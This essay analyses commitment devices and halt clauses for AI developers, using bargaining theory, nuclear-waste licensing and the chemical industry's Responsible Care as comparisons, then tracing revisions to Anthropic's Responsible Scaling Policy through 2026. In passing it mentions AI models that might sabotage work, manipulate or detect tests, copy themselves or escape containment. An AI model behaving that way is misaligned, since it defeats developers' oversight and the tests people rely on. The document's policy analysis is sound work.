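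A **commitment device** makes a promise more believable. It is an arrangement made in advance that removes the option of breaking the promise or adds a penalty for doing so. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Simply saying that he won't pay more would not convince the seller. Instead, he can make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he does. Paying more would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he only needs to show the seller the bet. Schelling also notes that the seller could pay the third party to release the man from the bet. Bets with many people would be harder to undo. Similarly, a developer that would owe a penalty to thousands of customers would find it harder to escape than one that would owe it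 to a single friendly investor.

Schelling observes that being open to lawsuits is useful to a company, because nobody would lend to or sign contracts with a company that could not be sued. Usually nobody has the right to sue a developer for breaking a voluntary safety policy, so the developer has to stake its reputation instead. Schelling says it can do that only if both the promise and the outcome are public.

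His advice on wording threats also suits halt clauses. He says a threat should leave as little room as possible for judgement, depend on visible acts rather than intentions, and draw a clear line even if it is somewhat arbitrary. For example, a rule may have to punish people for carrying weapons because nobody can see whether they intend to use them. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. This was not plausible because the agency had not fixed the basic amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether a country had gained or lost. A developer that promises a "substantial fraction" of its effort for safety without giving a figure has the same problem.

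Vague terms do the most harm when the condition is about to be met. Schelling points out that at that moment, the party making a threat and the party being threatened both want to avoid having it carried out, and both will look for an interpretation of the terms that lets them do so. Similarly, a developer and a government that wants to stay ahead of China might sincerely agree that a model has not met the condition.

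A penalty is large enough to deter a developer from breaking a promise only if the expected loss exceeds the gain. Suppose, with invented figures, that breaking the promise would gain the developer $3 billion and that exposure would cost it $10 billion in fines, lost customers and departing staff. If *p* is the chance of exposure, the expected profit from breaking the promise is 3 − 10*p* billion dollars. The promise holds only if this is negative, so *p* must be more than 30 percent. At 20 percent, breaking the promise still brings in an average of $1 billion.

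Both sums may change by the time the company has to keep its promise. The gain from carrying on is probably largest when a model reaches the trigger, because the model is most valuable then. If the gain rose above $10 billion, even certain detection would not be enough to deter the company. Stopping may also make the company less valuable to its investors, which adds to the gain from carrying on. The chance of detection, *p*, matters just as much. It is close to zero for a promise that depends on what a company's leaders believe, so hardly any penalty would be large enough to deter them from breaking it.

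### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) compared two ways a state can show it means what it says. Leaders can tie their hands, for instance by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning. Or they can sink costs by spending money immediately, for instance to mobilise troops. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with distinguishing commitment from signalling, which writers on international relations had often confused.

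Money an AI developer has already spent on safety research may show what it cares about today, but it doesn't make halting more attractive, because the money is gone whether or not the developer later halts. A penalty for breaking the halt clause does make halting more attractive when the developer has to decide, and a developer that keeps its word never incurs it. A developer that offers only past spending as evidence has therefore addressed doubts about whether it means the promise, but not about whether it will keep it.

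In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but they also run a greater risk of war because a leader who can't back down may have to fight. Leaders in the model never bluff with either kind of signal, though Fearon admits that real leaders sometimes do. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, offers a possible reason. Mobilisation costs money but also improves a state's chances in a war, and bluffing becomes possible in a model that includes both effects. Developers' spending on safety often has more than one use too, because a team that learns to monitor a model can help the company sell it or decide to withhold it.

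### When rivals race

The discussion so far has considered only one developer, but a race changes what a developer can promise without losing too much. The table below uses invented payoffs to illustrate this. The first number in each cell is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's, with higher numbers better.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

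Suppose A and B each choose whether to stop or continue. If B stops, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by stopping. Continuing is therefore the rational choice for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 1, though each would have got 3 if both had stopped. Schelling describes a game with this structure and concludes that the players can reach the better outcome only if they trust each other or can make enforceable promises.

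The offer "I stop if you stop, and otherwise I continue" can solve the problem if the developer making it is bound by it. When A makes this offer, B gets 3 by stopping and 1 by continuing, so B stops. The second half of the offer is believable without a commitment device, because A would continue anyway if B did. The first half needs one, because once B has stopped, A can get 4 by continuing. A halt clause with a competitor clause, such as Anthropic's, resembles this offer in form. To have the same effect, the policy would also have to prevent the company from continuing after its rivals had stopped, and let somebody else judge whether they had.

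Repetition can partly substitute for a binding promise. Suppose the developers choose again every month, with a 90 percent chance each time that the race goes on for another month, and that once one of them catches the other cheating, both continue for good. A developer who cheats unnoticed for *n* months gets 4 in each of those months and 1 in every month after that, instead of the 3 a month it would get by staying honest. Honesty is the better choice as long as 0.9ⁿ is at least one third, so the agreement holds if cheating is caught within ten months but not if it takes eleven. If a secret lead could win the race outright, inspectors would have to catch cheating much sooner.

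The table also changes if an unsafe model would hurt the company that built it. The reward for racing ahead alone might then be 2 instead of 4. Each company would do best by stopping if the other stopped, so a joint halt would need no penalties, only a reasonable expectation that the other side will stop. If the other side continues, stopping still yields 0 and continuing yields 1. That would change only if a developer believed that its own work added a good deal to the danger its rivals were already creating. Much therefore depends on whether the companies agree about the danger, because a developer that values racing alone at 4 will cheat on an agreement that its rival, assuming a value of 2, expected to hold without penalties.

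Schelling also suggests starting small. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, whoever pays first risks being cheated. If they take turns making many small payments, neither risks more than one payment. Developers could likewise begin with a week-long pause or a modest cap on one kind of training run, and let outsiders confirm each step before the next. This would be too slow if a dangerous model were a few months away, which is a reason to start before a dangerous model is that close.

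### Two applications to AI

In 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and a large group of co-authors applied the idea of verification to AI developers in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They argued that companies had published plenty of ethical principles and now needed to make verifiable claims, specific enough to be false and open to outside evidence. They discussed institutional tools, such as third-party audits and bounties for people who find safety problems, software tools, such as audit trails, and hardware tools, such as precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. In the invented example above, such tools raise *p*. An audit trail can't make a developer want to stop, but it makes continuing in secret harder. It would also let a developer prove how much computing power it had given to safety.

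Three years later, *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applied costly signals to AI. It was published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and Toner was also on OpenAI's board at the time. The report keeps Fearon's two categories and adds costs that a sender bears in instalments, such as continuing inspections, and costs that it can recover over time if it behaves well. It is mainly for governments that need to read each other's intentions, but it also covers companies.

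One of their examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. They read this as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT seemed to have set off. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first, which would have been harder for a company that cared only about sales. But from outside, a delay for safety looks much like a delay because the product isn't ready. The signal would have been stronger if Anthropic had said beforehand what it was waiting for and let somebody inspect the finished model.

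CSET also warns that signals can be noisy and that transparency may conflict with privacy and security. A developer that let outsiders examine every detail of how it protects its model weights might reassure the public but also help someone steal them. The developer can reduce this risk by admitting a few vetted inspectors who publish only their conclusions, but the public then has to trust the inspectors.

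### What the models leave out

These models treat a company as one person with fixed aims, but a developer has thousands of employees, some of whom joined because they worry about AI. If the company breaks a promise, they may leave or tell a journalist, which makes exposure both more likely and more damaging. Spence's theory can accommodate this, since he counts psychological burdens among the costs of a signal. But a sense of mission can also make a promise to stop less believable. People convinced that their company is the most careful one may see staying ahead as a duty and be more reluctant to stop than a calculation of fines would predict.

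The models also depend on somebody knowing whether the condition has been met. The 83 percent in the earlier example is confidence that the developer is sincere, not that its AI is safe, and a sincere developer can still misread its tests. Uncertainty about the danger also weakens penalties, because nobody can prove that a developer broke its word if experts disagree about whether its AI model has reached the trigger. The developer could then escape a penalty without hiding anything, as long as one respectable expert agreed with it.

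Finally, tying one's hands is harmful if the rule is wrong. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that Schelling's account misdescribes the Cold War. In his view, states avoid tying their hands because they don't want to be dragged into the wrong war, above all a nuclear one. Developers have a similar reason to want flexibility, since early triggers will probably contain mistakes. But a developer that can't escape a mistaken halt loses time and money, and perhaps its lead to someone less careful, whereas a state bound to a mistaken threat may end up in a nuclear war. If the danger from AI is as serious as developers say, continuing when they should halt is usually a worse mistake than halting unnecessarily, so they can reasonably tie their hands more tightly than a nuclear power can.

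A promise can also allow for revision without letting the developer change it on impulse. Kydland and Prescott recommend rules simple enough that everybody can see when a policymaker departs from them, with institutions that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. They suggest, for example, a two-year delay before new rules take effect. Two years may be too long for AI, and the exception for emergencies is risky, because a company about to lose its lead to a rival will always see that as an emergency. A developer could let somebody with no stake in the race decide what counts as an emergency.

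## How conditional promises fared in other industries

Nuclear power is the closest historical comparison to building AI now and solving alignment later. Companies started running reactors before anybody had a permanent place for the waste, expecting somebody to find one in time. A reactor uses up its fuel rods in four to six years. The spent rods emit enough radiation to kill a person standing next to them within minutes, and stay radioactive for thousands of years. American plants had only small pools for them, because the industry expected to reprocess the fuel and reuse some of it. This mostly didn't happen, and by 1983 some 8,000 metric tons of spent fuel had piled up, according to the Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw.

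Experts have long agreed that the likely solution for nuclear waste is to bury it deep underground in a geologic repository. California, Sweden and the US federal government each turned that expectation into a legal test, but the tests were very different.

### California: no new reactors until disposal exists

In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until there was a "demonstrated technology or means" for permanently disposing of high-level waste. A federal agency had to approve the technology, and the state's Energy Commission had to find that it existed. The legislature could then nullify the finding. The utilities that wanted to build had no say in whether the condition was met, and the ban did not depend on what other states did. In the terms used for AI, it was a halt clause with outside judges and no competitor clause. The statute, as quoted in LegiScan's *CA AB65*, exempts four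 existing reactors by name.

Two utilities sued in 1978, arguing that federal law did not allow states to impose such a condition. They lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), with all nine justices agreeing on the result. According to Tarlock's *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (1983), this surprised many observers. The Court held that only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but that states may decide whether a plant makes economic sense. It accepted California's explanation that the condition had an economic purpose. If the spent-fuel pools filled up and the waste had nowhere to go, reactors might have to shut down, and customers would have paid for plants that couldn't run.

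Nobody has met the condition. A 2026 California State Senate analysis still lists it as existing law. According to the American Nuclear Society's *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium*, the state's only operating commercial reactors are at Diablo Canyon, one of the exempted plants. The law may not be the only reason California has no newer nuclear plants, because utilities in the rest of the country also nearly stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s.

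The law stopped construction but did little to bring a repository closer. It put pressure on utilities, which could not solve the problem because the federal government was responsible for developing and licensing disposal technology.

Fifty years later, legislators are trying to loosen the condition. A bill introduced in February 2026 would have let California approve reactor designs that the federal government has licensed since 2005. Its sponsor argued that the state must consider nuclear energy to reach its clean electricity targets, according to Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026). By the time the bill reached the floor of both chambers in August, CalMatters's summary described a study of nuclear power, due by 2028. New Jersey went further in 2026 and replaced a similar condition. According to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door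 to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*, the governor's office called the old condition "an outdated standard that cannot be met", and the state can now approve a plant if its waste will be stored safely.

That argument is somewhat suspect, because a condition that nobody has met in fifty years may be unreasonable, but it may also be working as intended while the problem remains unsolved. California's condition lasted partly because loosening it takes a public vote of the legislature, whereas a company can loosen its own policy in a board meeting.

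### Sweden: a design on paper

Sweden's Stipulation Act of April 1977 was a compromise within the coalition that had governed since 1976. The Centre Party opposed nuclear power, and its partners, the Liberals and Conservatives, supported it. The act did not affect the six reactors already running, according to the anti-nuclear campaign Folkkampanjen, and applied to reactors whose owners had not sought final approval by October 1976.

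In the English wording given by the nuclear waste company SKB, the act barred a reactor owner from loading fuel without the government's special permission. To get it, the owner could produce a contract for reprocessing the spent fuel and show "how and where" the remaining waste could be put in "absolutely safe" final storage. Owners who did not plan to reprocess could get permission another way.

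A finished reactor earns nothing without fuel, so the power companies hurried to design a waste repository. *Model or Muddle?*, a study of Swedish waste policy, reports that they launched a project called KBS to do this while the Ringhals 3 reactor was waiting for its licence. The state power company then applied for permission, supporting its application with a French reprocessing contract and a KBS report on how to handle the waste.

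The ministers had to decide whether this was "absolutely safe". No engineer can prove absolute safety, so in practice the phrase meant whatever the government of the day would accept, though it sounds stricter than anything in California's law. The coalition broke up over nuclear power in October 1978. A Liberal government accepted the design the following year, after more test drilling, and Ringhals 3 started up in 1980, after a referendum allowed it. *Nuclear politics in Sweden*, a journal article, attributes the fall of two governments to the atmosphere that the wider dispute created.

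In 1980 Sweden had no repository and had not chosen a site for one, and construction began only in 2025. But the law required owners only to show how storage *could* be done, so a convincing plan was enough, whereas California required a technology that had already been demonstrated. An AI developer that promises to show how it "can" control a model before releasing it could likewise keep that promise with a convincing plan.

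The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden* credits the 1977 legislation with laying the basis for the country's leading position in managing used fuel. The association represents the industry and has reason to be generous, but the law did make the companies start serious work on disposal within months. Unlike California's law, it imposed the halt on those able to do the work. AI developers are in a similar position to the Swedish companies, since they employ many of the researchers who would have to solve alignment. A halt clause would therefore give them a strong reason to fund that research, but also to get a merely plausible plan approved.

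### The NRC: a date that kept moving

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, had no halt clause. In 1979 a federal appeals court told it to consider whether there was "reasonable assurance" that plants would have somewhere to send their waste before their licences expired and, if not, whether the waste could safely stay on site. The NRC responded in 1984 with its waste confidence findings. It forecast that a repository would be available by 2007–2009, and found that spent fuel could safely stay at a plant for at least 30 years after the licence expired.

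In 1990, six years after its earlier estimate, the NRC moved the expected opening back by at least sixteen years, to 2025. In 2010 it stopped giving a date and said that a repository would be available "when necessary". It also extended the period of safe storage from 30 years to 60. By then the Department of Energy had abandoned Yucca Mountain, the planned site, after twenty years of work, and had no other site in prospect.

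The NRC made the forecast and also issued the licences that relied on it. Its findings applied to every plant, so opponents could not challenge them when a particular plant applied for a licence. The only consequence of a missed date was that the NRC set a new one.

Four states, a Native American community and several environmental groups challenged the 2010 version in court and won in the D.C. Circuit's *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012). The judges doubted that political obstacles would allow a repository, but they did not rule that the forecast was wrong. They ruled against the NRC because federal law requires agencies to study the environmental consequences of major decisions, and the NRC had never studied what would happen if no repository opened. The court wrote that the NRC apparently had "no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository", and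 held that even a "reasonable assurance" of success left too large a chance of failure to ignore.

The court also rejected the NRC's argument that leaks from the storage pools were a minor concern because past leaks had done negligible harm to people's health. The judges replied that the NRC could infer very little from this about future decades, because local conditions or "sheer luck" might have kept the earlier leaks harmless. An AI developer that cites years without a catastrophe is making a similar inference. The developer's inference is weaker because each new model can do things that the last one could not, whereas the NRC was at least judging the same pools.

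The NRC held back final licences for about two years while it wrote a new analysis, which covered the possibility that no repository ever opens. The D.C. Circuit (2016) upheld the analysis and noted that the country still had no permanent solution. The year 2025 has now passed without one. The lawsuit forced the NRC to plan for the possibility that it was wrong, but it did not get a repository built.

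### Where the comparison fails

The forecasts were wrong for decades, but the waste has mostly sat in pools and casks without a disaster. That was a reasonable fallback because scientists know what spent fuel emits and how to shield people from it, and the fuel does not become more capable or try to escape. Nobody has yet shown that there is an equally dependable way to contain a misaligned system smarter than the people containing it, so this history is less reassuring about what happens if alignment research is late.

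Governments also had more time to deal with nuclear waste. Utilities needed 12 to 14 years to plan a reactor, according to the 1983 opinion, so governments could argue, sue and change the law before anyone loaded fuel. AI developers release new models every few months. California, Sweden and the NRC also already had the power to withhold permission and only had to decide when to use it, whereas an AI developer that writes its own safety framework does not need a comparable licence to train its next model.

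### Responsible Care: a code without sanctions

A chemical industry programme called Responsible Care is a better match on enforcement. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, created it in 1989. Thousands of people had died in an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 percent in ten years. Every member had to adopt the programme's ten principles and more than a hundred management practices.

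The practices specified what companies should do but not what they should achieve. Members had to reduce pollution continually, for example, but each company set its own target and could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check their grades. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so for failing to meet the code.

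King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than chemical companies that had not joined. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members. These were mostly large, and together they owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's total with what they would expect from a facility of its size in its branch of the industry.

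Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some statistical models they improved more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but few companies joined or left during the period, so this stricter test had little power to detect a difference. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about claiming that the programme did harm, and are more confident that it did not speed up members' improvement.

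Without the comparison group, the programme would have looked like a success, because toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period and a member could truthfully have pointed to its own falling emissions. AI developers can likewise point to safety methods that have improved since they published their frameworks, but that does not show the frameworks caused the improvement.

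Later research makes the programme's record look worse on pollution but better on accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion paper, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimate that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by 69.3 percent, or about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants. Another method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

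A plausible reason for the difference is that an accident damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, while neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution. If so, the natural incentive that Zuckerberg relies on would do much more to prevent failures that hurt the developer than to reduce risks that fall on everyone else.

The association tried to remedy this by making third-party certification mandatory from 2005, which seems to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Neither result proves that certification had no effect. But an inspector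 who certifies that a company follows its own procedures may learn little about how much it pollutes. An auditor who checks only that an AI developer ran the tests it promised would have the same problem.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects American reactors and that one scholar credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The institute twice gave the NRC its assessment of a member, and the NRC inspected the member and in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute also had fewer members to monitor than Responsible Care, and regulation limited the competition between them. There are also few frontier AI developers, but they compete hard, and no such regulator backs a voluntary safety framework.

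## Anthropic's scaling policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, like the chemical companies in Responsible Care, writes its own safety code, and it can change the code without a regulator's approval. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The first three revisions kept the halt clause. The fourth, in February 2026, replaced this general duty to stop with duties that apply only when Anthropic's rivals are in certain positions.

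### The original promise and its first revisions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes the 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm until the company had measures that would keep the risks acceptable. Keeping this commitment would require a pause if the safeguards were late. The summary makes no exception based on what competitors do, although a footnote in the same version does.

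Version 1.0 tied the promise to fairly specific rules. Anthropic sorted models and safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It had to test its models every three months, put 1 percent of compute into drawing out their abilities, and leave a sixfold margin of scale between the model it tested and a dangerous one. One trigger for stronger safeguards was a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic also promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was building models at the level below.

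In version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic kept the promise not to train or deploy without safeguards but gave itself more room to decide when it applied. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from danger, and it dropped the 1 percent and sixfold figures. Self-copying became a "checkpoint" that called for more testing instead of a trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic had sensible reasons for these changes, since a fixed test can miss a new danger and the company had concluded that models with the original level of autonomy would not need the stronger safeguards. But outsiders find it much harder to judge whether an argument written inside the company is good enough than to understand that a model has passed a named test.

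Anthropic also checked how well it had followed version 1.0. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It changed the tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- Some of its tests left out basic ways of bringing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
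- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not predict that margin with confidence.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It deserves some credit for publishing the list, since outsiders would hardly have noticed a three-day delay. The weak tests were probably the most serious lapse, because a halt clause is useless if the tests miss the ability that should trigger it. Anthropic responded to the weak tests by tracking such gaps. It responded to the other three lapses by changing the policy, for instance by allowing six months between tests instead of three. One of the two lessons it drew was that its policies needed to be more flexible.

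In version 2.1 (March 2025), Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in the changelog that it had given up the older promise, but mentioned only the new one on its updates page. It had previously had to write down the next tests before it had a model that might pass them, but could now wait until a model was much closer. Version 2.1 also made the policy stricter in one respect, by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states to develop weapons.

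Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) narrowed the range of attackers covered by the security standard for ASL-3, the next level of safeguards. The standard had already excluded the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak, a way of talking a model out of its restrictions, was more likely to cause this than theft. That argument is reasonable for amateurs, but Anthropic made the change eight days before it first activated the ASL-3 safeguards. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic changed the standard to improve it or because it was about to miss the old one.

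By early 2026 the company was having trouble telling whether its models had reached another trigger. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic had to identify the main risks of misalignment and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised. Version 3.0 of the policy followed two weeks later.

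### Separating plans from recommendations

Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 of the policy as a way to keep what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. This version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic hopes to promote these recommendations through its own example, research and lobbying, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

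Version 3.4 lists Anthropic's own plans alongside its recommendations for developers on four dangers. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns AI that automates research. For misaligned AI, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to use its **Risk Reports**, public assessments that it must issue every three to six months, to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk. It expects to meet its recommendation but gives no guarantee, partly because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests. For automated research, it expects only to "lead the industry" in practices that reduce risk.

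The policy also lets Anthropic justify going ahead by its **marginal risk**, the risk its models add to what other developers' systems already impose. If it relies on this argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic had already written in the footnote to version 2.2 that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because its own added risk would then be small. In that case, it said, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into making the case for regulatory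 action to the US government. Version 3.4 turns marginal risk from a footnoted exception into an ordinary part of the policy and requires a fuller explanation.

### When Anthropic must delay

Appendix A, which covers competitors, is now the only part of the policy that imposes a firm duty to delay. The wording below is from version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still in force on 12 November, when Zinner (2026) examined it in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

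Anthropic first has to decide whether it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that it concludes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model that helps experts design new biological weapons but falls short of that threshold would not qualify, so the appendix would not require Anthropic to delay it.

If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. But this duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A company four months ahead would therefore have to wait about four months at most, even if it had not solved the safety problem.

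If competitors are close, Anthropic considers whether all of them can make a strong safety argument. If it has strong evidence that they can, it must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does.

The appendix's only other term requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could copy it at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic need not delay anything in the meantime.

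The duties to delay fit into a table.

| | All competitors have strong safeguards | At least one has weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic has a clear lead** | Delay until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead | Delay until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead |
| **Rivals are close** | Delay until it matches their safeguards | No duty to delay |

The bottom right cell describes a close race in which at least one company is careless. This is probably the most dangerous of the four cases, since the companies have the least time and the weakest protection. It is also the case where people would most want a halt clause.

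In practice, Anthropic also has no duty to delay when it is unsure whether it must. It has to delay only if it has clear evidence of its lead or strong evidence about every close rival, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

A requirement for evidence about *every* close rival is also hard to satisfy. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four close rivals has an independent 80 percent chance of being able to make a strong safety argument. The chance that all four can is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. With eight rivals, it falls to about 17 percent. A single careless newcomer could release Anthropic from its duty, even if every established company had behaved well.

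The appendix also would not solve the problem if every company adopted it. Suppose two developers adopt the same appendix, and each has a highly capable model that it cannot show to be safe. Each sees a close rival with weak safeguards, so both could keep racing without violating the policy.

Appendix A contains nothing quite like the offer "I stop if you stop," which would cover this case. When rivals are close, Anthropic's duty depends on whether they are safe, not on whether they are willing to stop. Anthropic could add a promise to halt whenever all its close rivals bind themselves to do the same and let outsiders check.

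In version 3.1 (April 2026), Anthropic also made clear that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. Readers of version 3.0 could have taken Appendix A for a complete list of the situations in which it might pause. The current text adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, even where the appendix does not apply. This helps employees who want to argue for a pause, but any company is free to stop making its own product, and that freedom becomes a commitment only when the company accepts that it must pause in some cases.

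Anthropic may still do more than it has to. Whether or not the appendix required it, the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. On the same day, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. That statement also goes further than the appendix, because it makes no exception for a close race, but it appears in an essay rather than in the policy the board has to follow.

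The board can also change the policy quickly. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect but need not give advance notice. It issued four revisions in the five months after version 3.0. Some tightened the rules, such as version 3.2, which gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. But version 3.4 requires Anthropic to give a fully unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons. The change leaves fewer employees able to notice a misleading public version.

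### How the research threshold moved

Since "highly capable" means crossing the threshold for automated AI research, the definition of that threshold determines whether Appendix A ever applies. Anthropic first added such a threshold in version 2.0, for systems that could significantly advance AI development. Version 2.1 split it into a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level research, and a higher one, a dramatic acceleration in the scaling of AI systems.

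Version 3.4 no longer has the entry-level threshold that Anthropic had found hard to rule out in February. The row on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers some of the same danger, but reaching that threshold creates no duty to delay under Appendix A. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements.

In version 3.0, Anthropic described the acceleration it had in mind as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1.

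An example in the policy's footnotes helps show how large the difference is. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use 3 times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective scale grows 9 times. Two years of progress in one year would mean an increase of 9 × 9, or 81 times. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress but computing power grows as before, the increase is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 times, which is one and a half years of normal progress. AI could therefore be doing a great deal of a company's research before overall progress doubled.

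Version 3.4 settled another ambiguity. Suppose a shortage of money or chips would have halved the pace of progress, but AI systems doing research doubled it again, so the overall pace stayed the same. Anthropic decided that this does not meet the threshold, even though progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise be. The threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster pace, and a steady overall pace might continue without accelerating.

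Under version 3.4, Anthropic reaches the threshold in either of two ways. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at least twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI.
- This is also at least twice the fastest pace that it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
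- It is plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Excluding a steady pace is reasonable if Anthropic is mainly worried about a runaway acceleration. But when AI does most of a company's research, fewer people understand how the company builds its next model, which makes oversight a problem even if progress looks no faster than before. The exclusion could leave such a company outside Appendix A for a long time.

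Both clarifications chose the reading of the threshold that was harder to meet. The second, in version 3.4, took effect only a week before 15 July, the date by which METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. Anthropic's August Risk Report had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

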